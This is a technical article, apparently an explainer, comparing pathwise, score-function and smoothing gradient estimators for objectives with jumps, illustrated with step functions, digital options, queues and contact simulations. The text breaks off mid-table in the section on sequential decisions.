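# Gradient estimation for discontinuous objectives: pathwise, score-function and smoothing approaches compared

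## What it means to differentiate an objective that jumps

Gradient estimation uses random samples to estimate how the average value of a quantity changes with its parameters. The quantity might be the waiting time in a queue, the payoff of a financial option or the score of a robot's controller. The gradient lists the average's partial derivative with respect to each parameter and points in the direction that raises the average fastest. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) traces five decades of work on the problem in supply chains, option pricing, traffic lights and reinforcement learning. Estimation becomes harder when the quantity has a jump (a discontinuity), a point where its value changes abruptly.

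### A test that gradient descent cannot pass

If a single parameter θ passes a test when it is at least 0, the objective is the step function H(θ), which equals 1 when θ passes and 0 otherwise. Its derivative is 0 everywhere except at θ = 0, where it does not exist.

Gradient ascent repeats the update θ ← θ + α × (derivative) to raise an objective, where α is the step size. At θ = −1 the derivative is 0, so θ stays at −1 however large α is or however many updates are made, even though a passing value lies one unit away.

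*Smoothing Methods for Automatic Differentiation Across Conditional Branches* (Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger, 2023) uses this same function to show the limits of automatic differentiation, in which software applies the chain rule to each operation of a program. The software correctly returns a derivative of zero, because a derivative describes only an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of θ and the jump lies outside it. Averaging over many values of θ doesn't help, since every derivative in the average is zero.

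### How an average can be smooth when no single trial is

Now let chance into the test. Write f(θ, w) for the outcome of one trial with parameters θ and random noise w, and

F(θ) = E[f(θ, w)]

for the expected objective, the average of f over the noise. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, pose the control of physical systems in this form, and they use a noisy step as their simplest example:

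f(θ, ε) = H(θ + σε),

where ε follows the standard normal distribution and σ sets the size of the noise. A trial passes when ε ≥ −θ/σ. The normal distribution is symmetric, so the probability of passing is

F(θ) = Φ(θ/σ),

with Φ the normal distribution function. Differentiating gives

F′(θ) = φ(θ/σ)/σ, where φ(z) = exp(−z²/2)/√(2π).

With σ = 1, the gradient is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399 at θ = 0 and 0.242 at θ = −1, where gradient ascent got stuck on the plain step. The gradient never reaches zero, but it gets very small far from the jump, falling to 0.0044 at θ = −3.

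Each trial still jumps, but a trial with noise ε jumps at θ = −σε, so the location varies from trial to trial. With σ = 1, raising θ from 0 to 0.01 turns about 4 trials in 1,000 from fail to pass and leaves the rest unchanged. These flips account for the whole rise in F, about 0.004, and dividing by 0.01 gives a slope of about 0.4.

Substituting x = θ + σε turns F(θ) into the integral of H(x) p(x; θ) over x, where p is the normal density with mean θ and standard deviation σ. The parameter now appears only in p, which is smooth in θ, so we can differentiate F without differentiating H.

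Not every kind of noise removes the jump. If w is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the average of H(θ + w) is 0 below θ = −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 from there on, so one jump has become two smaller ones. The noise has to spread its probability continuously across the places where f jumps. In *Dimensional Peeking for Low-Variance Gradients in Zeroth-Order Discrete Optimization via Simulation*, Andelfinger and Cai (2026) say only that a random simulation full of branches may still be continuous in expectation.

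### Where jumps come from

Real objectives acquire jumps in at least four ways.

- Bodies touch or fail to touch. Suh and colleagues consider a ball thrown towards a wall, with the distance travelled as the score. A throw that strikes the wall loses its speed, while one that just clears the top flies on, so the distance jumps at the boundary between them. (Many simulators replace such jumps with continuous but very steep contact models, which bring troubles of their own.)
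- A program takes one branch of an if-else statement or the other. In a traffic simulation, say, a driver changes lane once the gap in the next lane exceeds θ metres. Keane (2022), in *Gradient Estimation and Variance Reduction in Stochastic and Deterministic Models*, points out that the switching condition of such a model never contributes to the ordinary gradient. Gradient descent can tune the behaviour within each branch but not the threshold that chooses between them.
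- The system makes a discrete random choice. Arya, Schauer and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Differentiation of Programs with Discrete Randomness*, give the case of a coin that lands heads (worth 1) with probability p and tails (worth 0) otherwise. The mean is p, so its derivative is 1. A program can simulate the coin by drawing a uniform random number u and returning heads when u ≥ 1 − p. For a fixed u, a small enough change in p almost never alters the result, and the derivative of the sampled outcome is 0.
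- A checker marks an answer right or wrong. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, study language models trained this way. The model samples answers to a question, the checker gives each a 1 or a 0, and the expected reward is simply the probability of a correct answer. Several popular training algorithms turn out to maximize that probability or an increasing function of it.

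The language-model case differs from the step example because the reward is a function of text, so it has no derivative with respect to its input. If we fix the random numbers used in sampling and gradually change the model's weights, the answer stays exactly the same until one word switches to another. But the probability of each answer changes smoothly with the weights, as the density p does in the step example.

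### Jumps and kinks

A kink is a point where a function's slope changes abruptly but its value does not. The absolute value has one at 0, as does max(0, x), the "rectified linear unit" common in neural networks. Kinks and jumps both leave a function without a derivative at isolated points, but they pose very different problems for gradient estimation.

Averaging the slopes of individual trials gives the correct gradient for the kinked function max(0, θ + ε) but not for the step H(θ + ε), where ε is standard normal. The slope of the kinked function is 1 when θ + ε is positive and 0 when it is negative, so at θ = 0 the average slope is 0.5. This matches the exact gradient of the expected value, Φ(θ). For the step at θ = 0, the average slope is 0, but the exact gradient is 0.399. In both cases, θ + ε is exactly 0 with probability zero. Ignoring that point does not affect the result for the kinked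 function, but for the step it leaves out the entire change in value.

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) states that averaging slopes requires the sampled function to be continuous in θ, though its derivative need only exist almost everywhere. Suh and colleagues prove their theorem under somewhat stronger conditions, including local Lipschitz continuity of the dynamics, which rules out infinitely steep stretches as well as jumps.

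An if-else statement isn't a problem in itself. The maximum of two numbers a and b is an if-else statement, but its two branches agree at a = b, where the program switches, so the function has a kink there rather than a jump. *Branch-Extended Automatic Differentiation* (2026) stresses that ordinary automatic differentiation follows only the branch the program took, and the slope on the other side of the kink may be quite different. This matters when optimizing a deterministic function that has its minimum at a kink, but it doesn't bias gradient estimates for an average over continuous noise. Estimates of second derivatives can still be biased, because the slope of max(0, x) jumps at x = 0.

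### Whose noise is it?

In the coin and language-model examples, the randomness is part of the problem, so the average F is the right objective whether or not we need a gradient. For a deterministic objective like the plain pass/fail test, we can add noise to θ purely to obtain a useful slope. Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger note that estimators built for random programs can be applied to deterministic ones in this way.

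Andrieu, Chopin and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of a class of gradient-free optimisation schemes*, use a variable U for the noise in evaluating the objective and a separate normal perturbation of the parameters for smoothing. In their worked example, a linear scoring rule has to rank positive cases above negative ones, and the objective counts the pairs in the wrong order. A tiny change in the weights either leaves every pair in the same order or swaps one. Averaging over a fixed data set only adds up finitely many step functions, so the objective still jumps, and the smoothness has to come from the perturbation of the parameters.

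If the noise is part of the problem, σ is a property of that problem, but if someone added the noise, σ is a setting, and changing it changes the function being optimized.

This is also why an estimator needs a stated target gradient, the exact gradient it is judged against. If the noise in the step example has σ = 1, perturbing θ with independent standard normal noise raises the total standard deviation to √2 and lowers the gradient at θ = 0 from 0.399 to 0.282. An estimator with mean 0.282 is then unbiased for the smoothed objective but has a bias of −0.117 for the original. Andelfinger and Cai describe perturbation-based estimators as unbiased for the smoothed function and biased for the original, and *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026) also treats the gap between the two gradients as bias.

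### Bias, variance and what each does to an optimizer

Let g be a random estimate of a target gradient t. Its bias is E[g] − t, the difference between its average value and the target. Its variance is E[(g − E[g])²], the spread of its values around their own average. The mean squared error combines them:

E[(g − t)²] = bias² + variance.

With many parameters, the same formula holds after summing over the coordinates. Averaging N independent estimates divides the variance by N and leaves the bias unchanged.

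Mean squared error can be a poor guide to choosing a gradient estimator for optimization. In the step example at θ = 0 and σ = 1, an estimator that always returns 0 has no variance, a bias of −0.399 and a mean squared error of 0.159. The simplest score-function estimator is unbiased there, but with a single draw its variance, and therefore its mean squared error, is 0.341. Averaging three draws lowers this to 0.114, which is enough to reverse the ranking. Even with one draw per step, an optimizer does far better with the score-function estimator, because the noise averages out over the steps.

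Over K steps of size α, with a roughly constant gradient t, the useful movement is αKt. Independent errors with standard deviation s partly cancel, so their sum grows only like αs√K. For the estimator above, s is 0.584, and the accumulated error falls from nearly 150% of the useful movement after one step to about 15% after 100 short steps. A constant bias b contributes αKb, which grows as fast as the useful movement, so taking more steps does not reduce its relative size.

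Bias can therefore change where the optimizer converges. Suppose effort is penalized, and the goal is to maximize Φ(θ) − 0.121θ². The exact gradient is φ(θ) − 0.242θ, which is zero at θ = 1, where the probability of passing is 84%. An estimator that omits the jump's contribution returns only −0.242θ. The optimizer then converges smoothly to θ = 0, where the probability of passing is 50%, with no noise to suggest an error.

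Bias in a gradient estimator matters when it changes the direction of the step or the point where the average step is zero. An estimator that always returned half the true gradient would be badly biased, but an optimizer using it would still stop at θ = 1.

Theory treats the two errors unequally as well. Keane sets out a standard guarantee for stochastic gradient descent, which assumes an unbiased estimate, a bound M on the average of its squared length, and a constant L that limits how quickly the true gradient can change. After K steps of size α ≤ 1/L, the average squared length of the true gradient at the points visited is at most

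αLM + 2(F(θ₁) − F_inf)/(Kα),

where F(θ₁) is the starting value and F_inf the lowest possible one. Variance enters through M. Smaller steps shrink the first term, and taking more of them shrinks the second, so a noisy estimator costs time. The guarantee has no such remedy for bias, since it assumes bias away at the outset. Mohamed and colleagues allow that biased estimators are sometimes useful but say that they need more care.

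Suh and colleagues observed the difference in a small simulation where a ball strikes a pivoting bar and the objective is the momentum transferred. Changing the parameters to transfer more momentum eventually makes the ball miss the bar. Optimization with the unbiased estimator converged to a safe optimum short of that point, while with the biased estimator the parameters moved past it and never recovered.

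### Three families of estimator

A *pathwise estimator* holds the random noise fixed and differentiates the function. It is also called reparameterization, infinitesimal perturbation analysis or the first-order estimator. A *score-function estimator* multiplies sampled function values by the derivative of the log-probability of the sample. It is also called REINFORCE, the likelihood-ratio method and, often, the zeroth-order estimator. *Smoothing* methods replace the function with its average over nearby inputs, or with a smooth approximation, and estimate the gradient of the replacement. Some papers call them mollification or randomized finite differences.

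Pathwise estimates omit the jumps' contribution to the gradient, which is why score-function and smoothing methods matter for discontinuous objectives. The families overlap. If one adds normal noise to the inputs of a deterministic program and applies the score-function estimator, the estimates average to the gradient of the program's normal-smoothed version, so the calculation is both a score-function method and a smoothing method.

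## Pathwise derivatives and the jumps they miss

Programs rarely draw a sample x directly from a distribution with parameters θ. They usually draw a number ε from a fixed distribution and then transform it with a formula, x = g(ε; θ). The parameters appear only in the formula, so the expected objective becomes

F(θ) = E[f(g(ε; θ))].

The pathwise estimator holds ε fixed and differentiates the quantity inside the brackets. By the chain rule, one draw gives the estimate

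f′(x) × ∂x/∂θ,

and averaging over N draws reduces the noise.

For a normal distribution, x = μ + σε, so ∂x/∂μ = 1 and ∂x/∂σ = ε. If f(x) = x², the two estimates are 2x and 2xε. They average to 2μ and 2σ, the exact derivatives of F = μ² + σ². For an exponential distribution with mean θ, x = −θ ln(1 − U), where U is uniform between 0 and 1, so ∂x/∂θ = x/θ.

Some distributions have no convenient formula. Standard samplers for the gamma distribution, for example, throw away some of their draws. Mohamed and colleagues describe a way round this for a single variable, which is to differentiate the cumulative distribution function P(x; θ) instead:

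∂x/∂θ = −(∂P/∂θ) / p(x; θ),

where p is the density. The program can then draw x by any method it likes.

### From queues to neural networks

Ho and Cao developed the method in 1983 as *infinitesimal perturbation analysis*, for systems such as queues that change state at discrete events. L'Ecuyer (1989), in *A Unified View of Infinitesimal Perturbation Analysis and Likelihood Ratios*, applies it to a single-server queue with exponential service times of mean θ. Lengthening one service delays that customer and everyone behind them until the queue next empties. The derivative of a customer's time in the system with respect to θ is therefore the total service time of that customer and everyone ahead of them in the same busy period, divided by θ.

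Suppose θ = 1, three customers arrive at times 0, 1 and 5, and their services take 2, 1 and 0.5. The second customer waits for the first, but the third finds the server free. The derivatives are 2, 2 + 1 = 3 and 0.5, with an average of 1.83. Computing them requires only one run of the simulation, at θ = 1.

Machine learning researchers took up the same calculation decades later, mainly for variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to a complicated one. Kingma and Welling called it the reparameterization trick, and Rezende and colleagues stochastic backpropagation.

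### When the derivative can move inside the average

The true gradient is the limit, as h shrinks to zero, of the average of the difference quotient

Q(h) = [f(θ + h, w) − f(θ, w)] / h.

The pathwise estimator takes the limit first, separately for each w, and then averages. It is unbiased if the two orders give the same answer. L'Ecuyer's conditions for this amount to four premises:

1. At the chosen θ, the derivative of f exists with probability one.
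2. For almost every w, f is continuous in θ throughout some interval around that value.
3. Within the interval, f is differentiable except at a countable set of points.
4. The largest absolute slope in the interval, B(w), has a finite mean.

Premises 2 and 3 let us apply a generalized mean value theorem, which gives |Q(h)| ≤ B(w). Premise 4 then lets us apply the dominated convergence theorem. Under this theorem, if random quantities converge and a single quantity with a finite mean bounds them all, their means converge to the mean of the limit. By premise 1, the limit of Q(h) is the pathwise derivative.

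In practice it's often easier to check that f is Lipschitz, meaning that for some constant k

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ k‖x − y‖

for all x and y. Haugh (2017), in *Estimating the Greeks*, a set of lecture notes on option pricing, calls this the key condition and the one that often fails. It bounds the difference quotient directly, by k times the rate at which x changes with θ. A Lipschitz function is also differentiable almost everywhere (Rademacher's theorem).

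The kinked function max(0, θ + ε) meets all four premises. It is differentiable in θ everywhere except at θ = −ε, and its difference quotient always lies between 0 and 1.

The step H(θ + ε) meets three of these conditions. It too has a derivative everywhere except at θ = −ε, and that derivative is 0, so the largest slope has a finite mean. But the step isn't continuous, so its slopes don't limit how far it can rise. At θ = 0, the difference quotient is 1/h when ε lies between −h and 0, and 0 otherwise. For h = 0.01 it equals 100 with probability 0.004, and for h = 0.0001 it equals 10,000 with probability 0.00004. Its mean stays close to 0.399 however small h becomes. Yet for any ε other than 0, the quotient is 0 once h is smaller than |ε|. A bound that covers every h must be at least 1/|ε| for negative ε, so its mean is infinite.

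The variance of the quotient also grows as h shrinks, roughly as 0.4/h. Haugh notes that the pathwise method applies to essentially the same problems where a difference quotient with shared random numbers has variance that stays bounded in this limit.

In a queue, a change in θ can swap the order of two events. *Structural Conditions for Perturbation Analysis Derivative Estimation* (Glasserman, 1991) requires that the state after both events be the same in either order, a condition that can be checked from the rules of the system. An arrival and a departure at a busy server with unlimited waiting room leave the same number of customers in either order, so the swap produces only a kink. If the waiting room is full, a customer who arrives just before a departure is turned away, while one who arrives just after it gets in. The later history then differs, and measures such as the average queue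 length can jump.

But continuity alone isn't enough. Forré (2026) gives a counterexample in *Sample-Smooth Spaces*, a mathematical treatment of differentiable random programs. Let C follow the standard Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean, and let f = cos(θC). Every sample is a smooth function of θ, but the average is F(θ) = e^(−|θ|), which has a kink at 0. The pathwise derivative at θ = 0 is 0 for every sample, although F has no derivative there. Premise 4 fails because the slopes have no bound with a finite mean.

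Forré also shows that premise 4 has to hold for the program as a whole, because it can hold for each of two random steps and fail when they run in sequence. Suppose the first step draws z from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1, and the second draws from a normal distribution with mean exp(z²). The derivative of the final sample then has an infinite average size at θ = 0.

### The boundary term

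The part of the gradient that a jump contributes can be found by splitting an integral. Let x = θ + ε, where ε has density p, and let f jump at x = a. Write f_L for the function to the left of the jump and f_R for the function to the right. The sample crosses the jump when ε = a − θ, so

F(θ) = ∫ f_L(θ + ε) p(ε) dε, over ε < a − θ, + ∫ f_R(θ + ε) p(ε) dε, over ε > a − θ.

Raising θ changes both integrands, and it also moves the dividing point to the left at speed 1. The first integral loses a strip worth f_L(a) p(a − θ) per unit of θ, and the second gains one worth f_R(a) p(a − θ). Adding everything up gives

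F′(θ) = E[f′(θ + ε)] + [f_R(a) − f_L(a)] × p(a − θ).

The first term is the mean of the pathwise estimator, and the second is the *boundary term*. If f is continuous, f_R(a) equals f_L(a) and the boundary term vanishes, so a kink at a does not bias the pathwise estimator.

The boundary term can also be understood as a flow of probability. As θ rises, probability moves along the x-axis and some of it crosses the jump. The density times the speed at the jump is the amount that crosses per unit of θ, and the jump size is the change in value per unit of probability that crosses. Parmas and Sugiyama (2021), in *A unified view of likelihood ratio and reparameterization gradients*, explain both pathwise and score-function estimators as ways to track this flow. They connect the two through the divergence theorem, which relates what happens inside a region to the flow across its boundary.

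The general formula allows many noise variables. Suppose f switches where some smooth function s(θ, w) crosses zero. For a ball thrown at a wall, s could be the height by which the ball clears the top. Let J be the value of f just on the positive side minus its value just on the negative side. If f is well behaved on each side, and s has a continuous density p_s near zero, then

∇F(θ) = E[∇f(θ, w)] + p_s(0) × E[J × ∇s | s = 0],

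where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to θ. The last expectation is an average over only those cases that land exactly on the boundary. The boundary term is still jump size times density times speed, averaged along the boundary. A function with several separate jumps has one such term for each.

Haugh's option examples show the difference between a kink and a jump. A call option pays the amount by which a share price ends above an agreed level, the strike, so its payoff has a kink there. A digital option pays a fixed sum, say $1, if the price ends above the strike and nothing otherwise, so its payoff jumps. This comparison uses the standard Black–Scholes model of share prices, with a share price and strike of $100, volatility of 30% a year, an interest rate of 5% and three months to run. The call's value rises by about $0.563 for each dollar added to today's share price, and the pathwise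 estimates average to exactly this slope.

For the digital option, every pathwise estimate is 0, so the entire gradient comes from the jump. The jump size is $0.988, which is $1 discounted for three months, and the density of the final price at the strike is 0.0266 per dollar. The speed is 1 because, at the strike, the final price moves one dollar for each dollar change in today's price. Multiplying these three numbers gives a gradient of 0.0263.

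The formula also works for discrete random choices. L'Ecuyer considers a service that takes time b with probability θ and time a otherwise. If the program draws a uniform number U and chooses b when U ≤ θ, the result jumps at θ = U. For a customer who finds the queue empty, the jump size is b − a, and the density and speed are both 1. The formula therefore gives b − a, which is the correct derivative of the mean time θb + (1 − θ)a, whereas the pathwise estimate is 0.

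### No variance and the wrong sign

Suh and colleagues point out that for the plain step function, where every pathwise estimate is 0, the sample variance is also 0. Someone who judged the estimates' accuracy by their spread would wrongly conclude that they were exact.

An estimate of zero at least leaves the parameter where it is. A small slope can make matters worse. Consider

f(x) = H(x) − 0.2x, with x = θ + ε,

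where ε is standard normal. Passing the test is worth 1, and each unit of x costs 0.2. The slope is −0.2 on both sides of the jump, so every pathwise estimate is −0.2, again with zero variance. At θ = 0 the boundary term is 1 × 0.399 × 1, and the true gradient is

−0.2 + 0.399 = +0.199.

The estimator has the wrong sign. Its bias is −0.399, the same as for the plain step, because the two functions have the same jump.

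| At θ = 0 | Pathwise estimate | Variance | True gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| H(x) | 0 | 0 | 0.399 |
| H(x) − 0.2x | −0.2 | 0 | 0.199 |

The expected objective here is F(θ) = Φ(θ) − 0.2θ, which equals 0.500 at θ = 0. The pathwise estimate is −0.2 for any number of samples, so one step of gradient ascent with a step size of 0.5 moves θ to −0.1, where F is 0.480. Moving θ to 0.1 instead would have raised F to 0.520.

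The pathwise estimate has the wrong sign wherever the normal density exceeds 0.2, which is for θ between about −1.18 and 1.18. Further out, few samples cross the jump, and the slope of −0.2 dominates. At θ = 2 the true gradient is −0.146, so the pathwise estimate has the right sign but is too large in magnitude. The error depends on how much probability lies near the jump, so an estimator that works well at one stage of an optimization can fail at another.

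Comparing averages at two nearby parameter values reveals the error. Between θ = −0.1 and θ = 0.1, F rises from 0.480 to 0.520, a slope of about 0.2. The comparison requires enough extra runs of the program to tell the two averages apart.

### Why a Dirac delta does not repair the estimate

One might object that the step does have a derivative, the Dirac delta. Physicists and engineers use this idealized spike, which is zero everywhere except at one point but has a total area of 1. If the derivative of H(θ + ε) is δ(θ + ε), its average is

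∫ δ(θ + ε) p(ε) dε = p(−θ),

which is 0.399 at θ = 0, the correct answer.

The integral is right, but sampling can't reproduce it. An estimator evaluates the derivative at random values of ε, and the delta is zero at all of them unless one equals −θ exactly. For continuous noise this has probability zero, so any finite sample gives an average of 0. Suh and colleagues call the delta "irreconcilable" with an expectation understood as the limit of sample averages.

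Suh, Pang and Tedrake (2021) prove this in *Bundled Gradients through Contact via Randomized Smoothing*. They write the derivative of a function with a jump as the derivatives of its two smooth sides plus a delta at the jump, and show that the average of sampled gradients converges, with probability one, to the integral without the delta. The average therefore misses exactly the jump size times the noise density at the jump.

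Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a draw could in principle land exactly on the jump. Even then, the program would take one branch or the other and return a finite slope, so the derivative would still miss the jump.

Integrating the delta analytically produces the boundary term, which a program can then estimate separately, as some of the methods discussed later do. Another option is to give the delta a small positive width, but this replaces the jump with a steep continuous function, and few samples land on the steep part.

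### What automatic differentiation does at a branch

Most people compute pathwise derivatives with automatic differentiation software. A program for the last example could return 1 − 0.2x if x ≥ 0 and −0.2x otherwise. At x = 0.3, the comparison is true, so the program computes 1 − 0.2 × 0.3. The software then differentiates the operations that produced this result. The constant 1 contributes 0 and the other term contributes −0.2. The comparison contributes nothing, because its output, "true", isn't a number that varies smoothly with x. But the constant 1 is in the result only because the comparison was true, and no derivative rule covers that dependence.

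This calculation is correct for the branch that ran. Forré describes precisely what it leaves out, using max(x, 0) as the example. If one cuts the number line at 0 and treats the two halves as separate spaces, the function is smooth on each half, but no smooth path can cross from one half to the other. For a function with a jump, those crossings produce the boundary term.

*Branch-Extended Automatic Differentiation*, a software package from researchers at Argonne National Laboratory, differentiates nearby branches as well as the one that ran. It covers operations such as abs, max and min, whose branches meet at a kink. The package first runs the program and records each place where the input lies within a chosen tolerance of a switch between branches. It then reruns the program once for every combination of nearby branches, with those branches fixed, and differentiates each run as usual.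 For the absolute value near 0, it can return both slopes, −1 and 1.

Using the extra gradients can make a large difference to a deterministic optimizer that starts on a kink. On a two-variable test problem with constraints, a standard solver failed before completing its first step. With the extra gradients, it reached a valid stationary point in 18 iterations. On a small denoising problem, they cut the number of function evaluations from 67 to 3. These two problems are illustrations, not a broad comparison.

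The number of combinations can double with each nearby kink. Even at the tightest tolerance tested, the typical evaluation took about three times as long as one with hand-written derivatives. The set can also contain slopes that the function never has. For example, the program t + max(t, 0) − max(t, 0) always returns t, so its slope is 1, but treating the two maxima as independent choices at t = 0 yields slopes of 0, 1 and 2.

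None of this supplies a boundary term. In the example above, both branches have a slope of −0.2, so collecting both slopes would give −0.2 twice. The branches differ in their values, and turning that difference into a gradient also requires the density at the switch and the speed at which the switch moves.

### Why the estimator is popular on smooth functions

The pathwise estimator is usually the first choice for smooth functions because its variance is often low. Suppose x = θ + σε and f is Lipschitz with constant L. Every sampled gradient then has length at most L, so the variance, summed over all the parameters, is at most L². Averaging N independent samples reduces this bound to L²/N. Mohamed and colleagues stress that the bound does not depend on the number of parameters, so a single sample can be useful even with thousands of parameters. If f is linear, the variance is zero and the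 estimate is exact.

Differentiating through the program also leaves out irrelevant terms. If a cost has a hundred components and a parameter affects only one, the derivatives of the other 99 are zero and add no noise. A score-function estimate multiplies the whole cost by a random factor, so those 99 components do add noise unless someone removes them first. L'Ecuyer notes that the pathwise method has a similar advantage in long simulations. The variance of the score-function estimate generally grows in proportion to the number of random draws whose distribution depends on θ. The pathwise method has no such draws because its noise comes from a fixed distribution.

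The bound is weak when L is large, however. For f(x) = sin(10x), with x = θ + ε and standard normal noise ε, the slope ranges from −10 to 10. The true gradient is almost exactly zero, so the large positive and negative slopes have to cancel on average, and the pathwise estimate has a variance of about 50. The simplest score-function estimate has a variance of only about 0.5, because it uses the function's values, which lie between −1 and 1. Replacing a jump with a steep ramp causes a similar problem, since the ramp's Lipschitz constant is the height of the jump divided by the width of the ramp.

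## Score-function estimators

A pathwise estimator differentiates f and therefore misses its jumps. A score-function estimator differentiates the probability density of the sample instead. Write the expected objective as an integral,

F(θ) = ∫ f(x) p(x; θ) dx.

Moving the derivative inside gives ∫ f(x) ∇p(x; θ) dx. A program can't estimate this directly by sampling from p, because the integral is weighted by ∇p rather than p. The *log-derivative identity*, which follows from the chain rule, supplies the missing factor:

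∇p(x; θ) = p(x; θ) ∇ log p(x; θ).

Substituting it gives

∇F(θ) = E[f(x) ∇ log p(x; θ)].

∇ log p is called the *score*. To make one estimate, a program draws x and multiplies f(x) by the score. The score points in the direction that makes x more likely, so samples with high f(x) move θ towards values that make similar samples more likely.

For the coin that lands heads (worth 1) with probability p, the score of heads is 1/p, so the estimate is 1/p with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 1, the correct derivative.

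Mohamed and colleagues list three conditions for moving the derivative inside the integral. The density must be continuously differentiable in θ, the product f(x)p(x; θ) must be integrable and differentiable in θ, and a single function of x with a finite integral must bound the size of f(x)∇p(x; θ) for every θ considered. These conditions do not require f to be continuous in x, and f can even be a black box.

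Several groups derived the estimator in the 1960s, one while working on the design of stable nuclear reactors. Researchers studying queues developed it again in the 1980s as the likelihood-ratio method, and Williams brought it to reinforcement learning in 1992 as REINFORCE.

Keane points out that automatic differentiation on its own leaves out the score terms. A programmer can add them by treating the sampled x and f(x) as constants and differentiating f(x) log p(x; θ).

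### How function values account for slopes and jumps

Integration by parts shows how the score-function estimator relates to the pathwise one. Let x = θ + ε, where ε has a normal density p, and let f jump at x = a from f_L to f_R. Raising θ shifts the density to the right, so its derivative with respect to θ is −p′(x − θ), and

F′(θ) = −∫ f(x) p′(x − θ) dx.

Now integrate by parts separately on each side of the jump. Provided f doesn't grow too fast, the terms at infinity vanish. The left side gives

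−f_L(a) p(a − θ) + ∫ f_L′(x) p(x − θ) dx, over x < a,

and the right side gives

f_R(a) p(a − θ) + ∫ f_R′(x) p(x − θ) dx, over x > a.

The sum is

F′(θ) = E[f′(x)] + [f_R(a) − f_L(a)] × p(a − θ),

which is the mean of the pathwise estimator plus the boundary term. The estimator itself doesn't contain a, so nobody has to find the jump. With several variables, the divergence theorem, through which Parmas and Sugiyama connect the two estimators, replaces integration by parts.

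The function H(x) − 0.2x is a good test of the score-function estimator because the pathwise estimate of its gradient has the wrong sign. With θ = 0 and σ = 1, suppose two draws give x = 1 and x = −1. The function values are 0.8 and 0.2, and the scores are 1 and −1, so the estimates are 0.8 and −0.2, which average 0.3. The expected value of the estimates is the true gradient, 0.199. Their variance is 0.261, so an average of 100 draws has a standard error of 0.051 and almost always has the right sign.

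If f has no jumps, the score-function and pathwise estimators have the same mean, and the choice between them depends largely on variance. Mohamed and colleagues compared them on quadratic, exponential and cosine functions. The score-function estimator had the highest variance on the quadratics, but no estimator had the lowest variance in every case.

### Variance and baselines

For the step function at θ = 0 and σ = 1, the score-function estimate equals ε if the trial passes and 0 if it fails. Its mean is 0.399 and its mean square is 0.5, so the variance is 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341.

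Failed trials contribute nothing to this estimate, but subtracting a *baseline* b from the function value lets them count. It leaves the mean unchanged because the average score is zero:

E[∇ log p(x; θ)] = ∫ ∇p(x; θ) dx = ∇1 = 0.

With b = 1/2, a passing trial has positive ε and contributes ε/2, while a failing trial has negative ε and contributes −ε/2. Every estimate therefore equals |ε|/2. The mean is still 0.399, but the mean square is 0.25 and the variance falls to 0.091. Without the baseline, the same accuracy would take almost four times as many trials.

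For a score s, the constant that minimizes the variance is

b* = E[f s²] / E[s²].

The best constant baseline, b*, often differs from the average of f, which is the usual choice. At θ = −1, the average is 0.159 and b* is 0.401. The variance is 0.342 with no baseline, 0.240 with the average and 0.182 with b*. b* differs between parameters because s does, and Keane considers a separate baseline for each parameter.

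Suh and colleagues use the outcome of a run with the noise set to zero as the baseline. For the step at θ = 0, this baseline is 1, so only failing trials contribute and the variance stays at 0.341. At θ = 1, it lowers the variance from 0.541 to 0.342.

A baseline can introduce bias if it depends on the sample from which it is subtracted. Using the average of a batch of N samples, for instance, multiplies the expected gradient by 1 − 1/N. Averaging the other N − 1 samples avoids this. (Language-model training often uses the average over a group of answers to the same question.)

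### What happens as the noise shrinks

For noise of standard deviation σ, the score is ε/σ, so the estimator's variance for the step at θ = 0 is 0.341/σ² without a baseline and 0.091/σ² with a baseline of 1/2.

| σ | True gradient | Variance, no baseline | Variance, baseline 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.399 | 0.341 | 0.091 |
| 0.1 | 3.99 | 34.1 | 9.1 |
| 0.01 | 39.9 | 3,410 | 908 |

The true gradient grows too, in proportion to 1/σ, so the relative error at the jump stays the same.

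On smooth functions the gradient doesn't grow with the variance as σ shrinks. Take f(x) = 1 + x at θ = 0, where the true gradient is 1. The estimate is ε/σ + ε², with variance 1/σ² + 2. Subtracting a baseline of 1 from f reduces the estimate to ε², whose variance is 2 for every σ. A baseline close to f(θ) prevents the 1/σ² growth wherever f is smooth. A baseline can't prevent this growth at a jump, because no constant is close to the values on both sides.

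If the noise serves only to provide a gradient, a larger σ can lower the variance, but it also makes the target smoother.

### Sequences of decisions

In a control problem, one run involves many random choices. Suppose a controller takes T actions in sequence. At step h, it draws an action a_h from its *policy*, a distribution π(a_h | s_h; θ) that depends on the current state s_h. The simulator then produces the next state.

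The probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so its logarithm is a sum. Only the policy's terms contain θ, which gives

∇ log p(run) = Σ ∇ log π(a_h | s_h; θ).

The estimate is the total reward times this sum. It requires no derivative of the simulator, so jumps caused by contact don't bias it. Suh and colleagues prove this for normal noise added to the actions, assuming that the policy is continuously differentiable and that the dynamics and costs grow no faster than a polynomial.

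They also bound the variance. Let each action have m components with independent noise of standard deviation σ, let B_V bound the total reward, and let B_π bound the size of the policy's derivative with respect to θ. The score of one action then has a mean squared length of at most m B_π²/σ². The products of scores from different steps average to zero, because the noise at each step is independent of everything before it. Adding up T steps and averaging over N runs gives

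variance ≤ (B_V² B_π² / N) × T m / σ².

For a robot arm with 7 joints, 200 steps, σ = 0.1 and both bounds equal to 1, the variance of a single-run estimate is at most 140,000 and may be far lower. If rewards accumulate over the run, B_V grows with T, and the variance bound grows as T³. The bound contains no derivatives of the dynamics, so stiff contact or chaotic motion doesn't raise it, though either can raise the variance of pathwise estimates.

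Much of the noise comes from multiplying each action's score by rewards that the action could not have influenced. Given everything before step h, the score of a_h has mean zero, so its products with earlier rewards add noise without changing the average. One can therefore replace the total reward with the *reward-to-go*, the sum of rewards from step h onwards.

For example, suppose a run consists of ten independent trials of the step test, all with θ = 0 and σ = 1, and each pass earns a reward of 1. The true gradient is 3.99. The variance of an estimate from one run depends on what multiplies each score:

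| Multiplier | Variance |
|---|---|
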